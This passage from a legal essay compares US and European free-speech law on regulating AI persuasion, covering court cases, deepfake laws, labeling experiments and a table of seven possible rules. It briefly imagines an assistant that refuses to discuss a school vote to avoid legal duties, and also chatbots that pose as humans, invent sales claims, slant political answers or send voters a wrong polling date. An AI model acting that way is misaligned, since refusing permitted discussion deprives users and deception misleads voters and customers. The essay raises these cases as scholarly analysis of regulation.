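This weakens one of the reasons behind *Animal Defenders*. The Strasbourg majority upheld the broadcasting ban partly because the group could still advertise online. Britain has left the EU, so the group is unaffected. But Ireland also had a broad broadcasting ban when the Court compared national laws, and a similar group there may now be unable to buy either television time or Facebook advertisements.

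Defenders of the regulation can answer that the companies made this choice and that anyone can still post for free. Paid reach also helps whoever has more money. But free posts mostly reach people who already follow a group, so a new campaign loses more without ads than an established party does. Some American stations likewise responded to the fairness doctrine by avoiding controversial issues, and AI developers might avoid political uses of their models if the law attached duties to them. An assistant that refused to discuss the school vote would comply easily, but residents would lose its accurate answers along with its slanted ones.

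### Vague words and late regulators

The most obvious objection to the European approach is that words like "manipulative" and "autonomy" are vague. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behavior. Few people know that much about any advertisement. Vague terms also invite strategic complaints. Anybody with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the authorities, so the no campaign in a referendum could report the yes campaign's chatbot as manipulative, much as the Democrats' allies complained about conservative radio.

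The Commission replies that officials must interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. It also suggests borrowing from consumer law, where European courts have long decided whether a misleading practice is likely to change what people buy. That experience will help with chatbots that sell things, but it gives less guidance on politics, where people disagree about which decision a well-informed person would make. For now, the ban's requirement of significant harm protects political speech better than its definitions do.

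Critics can also say that enforcement is too limited for any of this to matter. Member states were supposed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but according to the Digital Omnibus, national systems were late. The same law makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for assistants whose developer also makes the underlying model, with some exceptions, and calls for the office to receive enough permanent expert staff. That should help with the largest assistants, but a national authority would usually remain responsible for a local campaign's chatbot built on somebody else's model. The Commission and the national authorities gained most of their enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how they will use them.

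### Seeking, receiving and thinking

American lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) argues that international human-rights law gives people a right to this output. For a global standard, she relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. On her reading, a person who asks a chatbot a question is seeking information, and one who shares its answer as part of her own speech is imparting it. Aswad therefore holds that a government restricting AI output must meet the treaty's conditions for limiting free expression. She adds that companies offering general-purpose AI services should respect the same right.

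The treaty gives users a firmer claim than *Mandel* does, because it protects seeking and receiving information in their own right, whether or not there is a human author. It still allows restrictions that are provided for by law and necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights. On this view, the dispute with Salib over whether AI output is speech matters less than whether a particular rule goes further than necessary. The treaty is weaker in practice than the Convention, since no court can enforce it with binding judgments against every country that has joined.

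Some critics of AI appeal to freedom of thought instead. Article 9 of the European Convention allows states to limit how people manifest their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) argues, among other charges, that generative AI built on scraped data threatens freedom of thought. If manipulation violated this right, a court would not have to weigh the harm against the manipulator's freedom of speech, as it must under Article 10.

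That makes the argument powerful but hard to use. Sermons, novels and school lessons all change what people think, so a right that allows no exceptions can cover only extreme interference. Judges would still have to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, and freedom of thought gives them no better way to do it. The argument works best for subliminal techniques, which people can't notice, and worst for a chatbot that openly lists reasons. It also applies to governments, because an official who can decide which arguments may influence a citizen's opinion threatens freedom of thought too.

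## Which rules for AI persuasion withstand the free-expression objections?

American lawmakers can't weigh a medium's power against its speakers' freedom the way the European Court of Human Rights did. Their rule has to survive whichever constitutional test a judge applies, and opponents will raise much the same objections to any draft. Some of those objections defeat a whole type of rule, while others mostly show how to write a better one.

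### When persuasion itself is the complaint

Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices with samples and studies. Pharmacies know what each doctor prescribes, and many sold that information to firms that compiled it into reports for the drug companies. Representatives used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. In 2007 Vermont barred the companies from using these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed. The legislature had found that debate about medicines was "frequently one-sided" because the makers of brand-name drugs ran expensive campaigns and doctors had no time to do their own research.

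The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down, 6 to 3, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Justice Kennedy reasoned that if marketing changes what doctors prescribe, it does so because they find it persuasive, and that the "fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

Vermont's complaint sounds much like the complaints about AI. One side had better information and more money, and it tailored its message to listeners who were too busy to check it. Suppose a state limited the length of chatbots' replies because experiments had found that slower, shorter replies change fewer minds. The state would be restricting speech because it persuades, which Kennedy said Vermont could not do.

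The best reply is that Vermont's law had weaknesses that a rule on AI could avoid. It let others use the same records, including speakers whose message the state liked. Vermont never argued that the representatives said anything false or misleading, and the listeners were trained professionals who could decline the visit. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which filed a brief on the winning side, quotes the qualifier that opens Kennedy's sentence, "Absent circumstances far from those presented here". A campaign bot that poses as a neighbor, or a sales bot that invents medical benefits, differs greatly from a drug representative with a real study, but a chatbot that openly gives a voter accurate reasons to support a school bond does not.

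### A new medium and old principles

Defenders of special rules often say that conversational AI is unlike anything the courts have seen. California made a similar argument about violent video games, which it barred shops from selling or renting to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Scalia answered by quoting a 1952 film case, which held that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. Sunstein mostly accepts this for AI but notes that much depends on how generally one reads "basic principles".

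California also lost on the evidence. The psychological studies found small effects that nobody could distinguish from those of other media, and the state had not restricted Saturday morning cartoons. Scalia took that omission as a sign that California might simply dislike one kind of speaker.

Lawmakers have better evidence about AI, because researchers compared it directly with debating champions and professional fundraisers and found it more persuasive. But these experiments measured persuasion, and after *Sorrell* a state can't treat persuasion as the harm. The state would have to show that the AI deceives people, pesters them or rushes them into bad purchases, and then explain why it lets human call centers do the same.

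The law journal article *It's All Fun and Games Until Someone Gets Hurt* criticizes the majority in *Brown* for examining interactivity only in passing and argues that more interactive games could justify reconsidering the issue. A chatbot that answers every objection is a better candidate for reconsideration than any game was in 2011, but someone would still have to show that its interactivity causes the harm.

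### Leveling the field

Some people would limit AI persuasion to keep political contests fair, so that a campaign with ten thousand agents can't drown out one with five volunteers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some speakers in order to strengthen others. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it protected independent political spending by corporations and rejected the argument that government may limit it because corporate wealth distorts debate.

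It is better to drop the equalizing argument than to look for a way around these cases. Both rulings upheld disclosure requirements, *Citizens United* by 8 votes to 1, so the government may help voters learn who is paying for a message even though it may not limit the spending. A rule against one operator posing as 400 residents doesn't depend on the equalizing argument either, since it would apply to a poor campaign as much as a rich one.

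The equalizing argument may not even favor limits on AI, since cheap tools help poor speakers most, as Justice Black argued about sound trucks.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

A law against "manipulative" AI would be hard to apply because it is unclear whether, for example, a sad story about one child would count as manipulative. Vague laws are especially dangerous for speech because careful people avoid saying anything that might be illegal, and officials can interpret the law to suit themselves. Sunstein thinks that even a law forbidding AI to produce any speech the First Amendment does not protect might be too vague to enforce, because the doctrine is so complicated that nobody could fairly face criminal charges under such a law.

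Lawmakers can avoid much of the vagueness problem by regulating specific acts instead of effects. An operator can tell whether its bot claimed to be human, kept texting after a refusal or quoted a false price. The European ban on manipulative AI uses vague terms and relies on a requirement of significant harm to limit them. An American judge might not accept that limit as sufficient for political speech.

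The July 2025 executive order on federal agencies' AI models, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", shows how officials could use even a word like "neutral" to influence what AI models say. It sets standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". If an agency ends a contract because a company broke these terms, the company may have to pay for removing the model. Critics objected that an order which singles out one side's ideas as dogma can't be neutral. They also expected companies to adjust the model they sell to everyone, because maintaining a separate one for the government is expensive.

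The order's defenders can point out that it covers only the government's own purchases, and that companies can meet part of the standard by disclosing the instructions they give their models. A regulator who applied the same standard to every chatbot would decide for the whole country which political opinions count as neutral.

### Seven rules compared

The table forecasts how seven kinds of rule would fare under American law. Courts have ruled on few of them in the context of AI, so the forecasts rely on comparisons with older cases.

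| Rule | Reason for it | Likely test | Who would enforce it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that the speaker is an AI | People may mistake a machine for a person | Lenient for sales, strict or nearly so for politics | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Good for sales, uncertain for politics |
| Consent and limits for uninvited automated outreach | Automation makes repeated interruption cheap | Intermediate, if it covers every subject | FCC, states, people who receive the messages | Good |
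| Testing and reporting persuasive capability | A few models serve many persuaders | Unsettled | A technical agency with small fixed fines | Fair |
| Liability for deceptive commercial persuasion | False sales claims cost people money | None for false claims, intermediate for truthful ones | FTC, state attorneys general, customers | Very good |
| Mandatory balance | Scarcity, which AI lacks | Strict | An agency that judges answers | Very poor |
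| Licensing | Scarcity, which AI lacks | Strict, with a presumption against permits to speak | A licensing agency | Very poor |
| Ban on AI political persuasion | AI persuades too well | Strict | Election officials, prosecutors | Very poor |

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Disclosure rules compel speech, which American courts treat with suspicion. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. A state may make advertisers include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

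*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed how narrow the exception is. California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned someone else's services and a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to add a 29-word notice to their advertisements in as many as 13 languages, which the Court found would drown out the centers' own message.

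A rule requiring a shop's chatbot to say "You are talking to an AI" when it sells mattresses fits *Zauderer* well, because the statement is true, short and about the service itself. The FTC and state attorneys general already police deceptive selling, so enforcement would need no new agency.

Rules for political conversations are harder to defend. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached charities. The Court applied its strictest test because fundraising appeals mix commerce with advocacy. But in a footnote it said a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. That footnote is probably the closest precedent for AI disclosure, because in both cases the listener learns what kind of speaker is asking, and the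 speaker can still make its case however it likes.

A disclosure rule can lose a First Amendment challenge even though it stops short of a ban. Montana requires a disclosure on election messages that use AI deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. The law's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, defended it by saying "It just requires disclosure," according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. A political committee had sent mailers that she said altered real photographs of candidates, but its lawyers denied that the mailers were fakes. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on First Amendment grounds, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

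The Montana law applied to one subject, elections, and to one type of content. A rule requiring every conversational agent to disclose that it is an AI, whatever the topic, would be easier to defend. It would be easier still if the agent had to do so only at the start and whenever someone asked.

### What labels do to persuasion

Lawmakers often hope that labeling AI-generated messages will make people more skeptical of them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly told some participants that the message came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about its source. The messages moved opinions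 by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds.

PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* points out two limits of this result. The researchers collected the data in 2024, when people had less experience with AI, and the messages were deliberately factual and logical. Labels seem to matter more when readers have little besides trust to judge by. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated less credible, even when the headlines were accurate. Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) found that every type of label they tried reduced belief in image posts on social media. But the result for arguments agrees with the election experiments, in which an AI persuaded participants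 even though they knew it would try.

These experiments suggest that a disclosure rule meant to make AI less persuasive will fail, and under *Sorrell* that purpose is itself suspect. A better reason for the rule is that people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine. Someone who knows can hang up without guilt, ask who runs it, or decide not to confide in it, even if its arguments affect her just as much. The experiments also weaken the objection that a short disclosure drowns out a campaign's message, since they suggest the message persuades equally well with the disclosure.

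A requirement to label all AI-written text is much harder to justify. Masnick argued in Techdirt in August 2026 that the burden of the European labeling duties falls mostly on people who use the tools properly. If a resident has a chatbot tidy up her letter to the newspaper, she is still the one speaking, and readers are not misled about that.

### Asking before calling

Consent rules for uninvited agents have the firmest precedents in political speech, because courts have upheld the consent requirement for recorded calls even when a candidate for governor wanted to make them. The requirement exists because the calls interrupt people, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the caller is. A legislature could extend the rule to text messages from AI agents, which current law usually doesn't cover. A more cautious version would let an agent write once and require it to stop after any refusal. Both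 versions need to bind the operator instead of the account, or the agent will come back under a new name.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, would limit AI regulation to "real, direct, and imminent harms". That is a good standard for rules about what an AI may say, but it is too strict for rules about unwanted contact, because one unwanted text does trivial harm and the problem comes from the total number. Towns could restrict sound trucks without waiting for an emergency.

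The FCC could enforce a consent rule, but it shouldn't be the only enforcer, given how it has treated ABC. The telephone law also lets people who receive illegal calls sue the caller without any official's permission. These lawsuits can be abusive, so the law should require plaintiffs to show that they received the messages themselves.

### Testing how persuasive a model is

A single AI model may carry on millions of conversations for thousands of customers, so the public can learn something about all of them from one test, while nobody can test every human canvasser in advance. This difference supports a rule that restricts no speech. Developers would have to measure how far their strongest models move opinions under standard conditions, how many of the models' claims are false, and whether the models favor one side without being asked to, and then publish the results.

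The constitutional test for reporting requirements is unsettled because reports are also speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The law would have made companies take public positions on divisive questions. A different California law makes AI developers disclose what they trained their models on, and a district court denied xAI's request to block it. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defended the law on appeal as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency. A measured score is more like a list of training data than a definition of hate speech, but a company could fairly object if officials chose which political positions to test.

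Whether a reporting rule would withstand these objections depends largely on what officials can do with the results. If a regulator could order a developer to lower its score, the rule would restrict speech for being effective, and *Sorrell* would apply. Officials could also use an unsatisfactory report as grounds for pressuring a developer. The FCC's stated reason for calling in ABC's licenses was that Disney had answered a questionnaire badly. A rule that imposed only a small fixed fine for a missing report, and gave officials no power over the product, would leave much less room for that kind of pressure. Like the European code of practice, it would miss most small open-weight models.

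### False sales talk

The Constitution does not protect a chatbot's false claim that a mattress will cure a customer's arthritis. Sunstein thinks that even a law requiring developers to keep false advertising out of their systems' output might raise no constitutional problem. The FTC, state attorneys general and the customer could all enforce a ban on such claims, mostly under existing laws. Restrictions on truthful advertising face intermediate scrutiny.

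When nobody chose the false claim, the shop should usually pay, because it picked the chatbot, profits from the sale and can correct the error. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Making the developer pay for every falsehood would be riskier, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in the bookseller's case, *Smith v. California*.

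This rule doesn't depend on a theory about AI, because a human salesman who promised the same cure would be equally liable. But it covers only sales. A political chatbot may also make false claims, and the state usually can't punish them.

### A message cap and a duty of balance

Lawmakers could defend both limits on volume and requirements for balance as ways to protect voters from a powerful persuader. Suppose one bill limited AI agents to 100 unsolicited political messages an hour, and another required AI assistants to give both sides of every public issue.

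The first part of the four-part test is whether the feature behind the rule is real. An agent can send far more messages than a volunteer and keep up every conversation that follows. So far there is little evidence that voters receive more messages than they can ignore, so the cap would be a precaution. Assistants can also favor one side, either because their developers want them to or because of their training data.

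The cap does reasonably well on distinctiveness, since people can't write that fast by hand. Ordinary bulk texting software can, though, and the cap ought to cover it too. The duty of balance fails on distinctiveness because newspapers, preachers and cable hosts also take sides. The Supreme Court refused to let Florida impose even a right of reply on a newspaper with a near-monopoly.

Unwanted messages interrupt people and fill inboxes, and courts recognized that kind of harm in the telephone cases. The evidence that slanted assistants cause harm is weaker. Experiments show that an AI instructed to argue for one side changes people's opinions, but they provide little evidence about an assistant that slightly favors one side while answering a question about property tax.

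The cap is poorly matched to the harm. At 100 messages an hour for ten hours a day, a campaign could reach each of a town's 10,000 voters once in ten days. It could also obey the cap while texting the same 100 undecided voters every hour. The cap therefore slows a mostly harmless campaign while allowing a harmful one. *Buckley* adds a legal problem. The Court distinguished spending limits from the limit on sound trucks in *Kovacs* because the noise rule governed how a truck operated, while the spending limits restricted how much people could communicate. An hourly cap on a whole campaign's messages is close to a spending limit.

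Using the word "political" in the rule is another mistake, because it would draw strict scrutiny, as South Carolina's ban on political robocalls did. A fairly simple fix is to limit any automated sender to one unanswered message per person per week, on every subject, counting all of its accounts together. This limit would target the interruption, let a campaign reach everybody, and probably get intermediate scrutiny. A phone company's records would show whether a sender had broken it.

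The duty of balance has no similar fix. An official would have to decide which sides of the school question count, whether to include people who want a cheaper building or a renovation, and how much space each side deserves. *Moody* also makes such a duty very hard to defend.

Florida's attempt to make social media companies more even-handed is still in court. Masnick reports that in June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle, who first blocked the law five years earlier, again wrote that the First Amendment protects content moderation but declined to rule for either side without a trial. The Vermont law that led to *Sorrell* also sought even-handedness, originally requiring drug representatives to tell doctors about alternative treatments. The legislature repealed that requirement, so the Court never ruled on it.

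### Permits for persuaders

Supporters of licensing want somebody to check a powerful system before it reaches millions of people, since a fine afterward can't reverse an election result. The argument has some force for capabilities like helping to build weapons, where the danger doesn't depend on persuading anyone. But licensing persuasion conflicts with a long-standing rule in American free-speech law, that government generally may not make people get permission before they speak.

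In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door. The permit was free and the mayor's office issued it routinely, but the Court found it offensive that citizens had to notify the government before talking to their neighbors. A license for campaign chatbots would be a heavier burden, because an agency would presumably have some power to refuse.

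Radio got an exception because of interference, which chatbots don't cause. The ABC case shows that officials can use a license to pressure a network without revoking it. Published test results would provide much of the information that a licensing agency would collect, without giving anyone the power to withhold permission.

### Banning AI from politics

California came closest to a ban, though its laws covered only deceptive media. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labeled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom denounced the video, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their *Kohls v. Bonta* page that they sued minutes later.

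One of the two laws, AB 2839, barred people from distributing realistic fake audio or video that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such material could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down under strict scrutiny.

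The judge agreed with California that deepfakes had misled voters, and he found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting its elections from them. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed fakes that flattered one, which he called viewpoint discrimination. It also set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for people like Kohls, and by letting any recipient sue, it allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar".

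The law also failed because California had not tried milder measures. Mendez noted that victims could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, and that the state could pay for public education. The plaintiffs' expert had pointed to existing fact-checking on social media through users' notes and Grok, so the judge in effect treated an AI system as one alternative to regulating AI. California had to prove that such measures would not work, but it offered no substantial evidence.

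Satirists could escape the ban by adding a disclaimer, but under the law's size rules the disclaimer would often fill the whole screen. A mandatory disclaimer, Mendez wrote, "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, because the same fake speech about open borders might help a candidate with some voters and hurt them with others. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video was illegal, the lawyer took no position.

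Shanlyn Park, a federal judge in Hawaii, reached a similar result in January 2026. Hawaii's law allowed jail terms for people who distributed deceptive AI media without a disclaimer during an election year. Park held that the state had not shown that educating voters would work less well, and that the law relied on the "value judgments and biases" of the agency enforcing it, according to The Washington Times (2026).

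California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* reports that Mendez struck it down too, but based his ruling on the federal rules that protect platforms and gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments. In January 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

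These are decisions by trial judges, and the order in *Kohls* protects only the people who sued from enforcement of AB 2839. Still, the decisions make a ban on AI political persuasion look hopeless. The deepfake laws targeted fabricated events that could fool a reasonable person, while a ban on persuasion would also cover a chatbot that told a resident who was paying for it and gave her three accurate reasons to vote for the school.

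Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could punish false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could allow only candidates harmed by the false speech to sue. Or it could limit the law to demonstrably false claims, such as those giving the wrong time, date, place or method of voting. The last option is the most useful against automated campaigns, because an AI agent can send ten thousand people the wrong polling date in an afternoon, and an official can easily prove the date is wrong.
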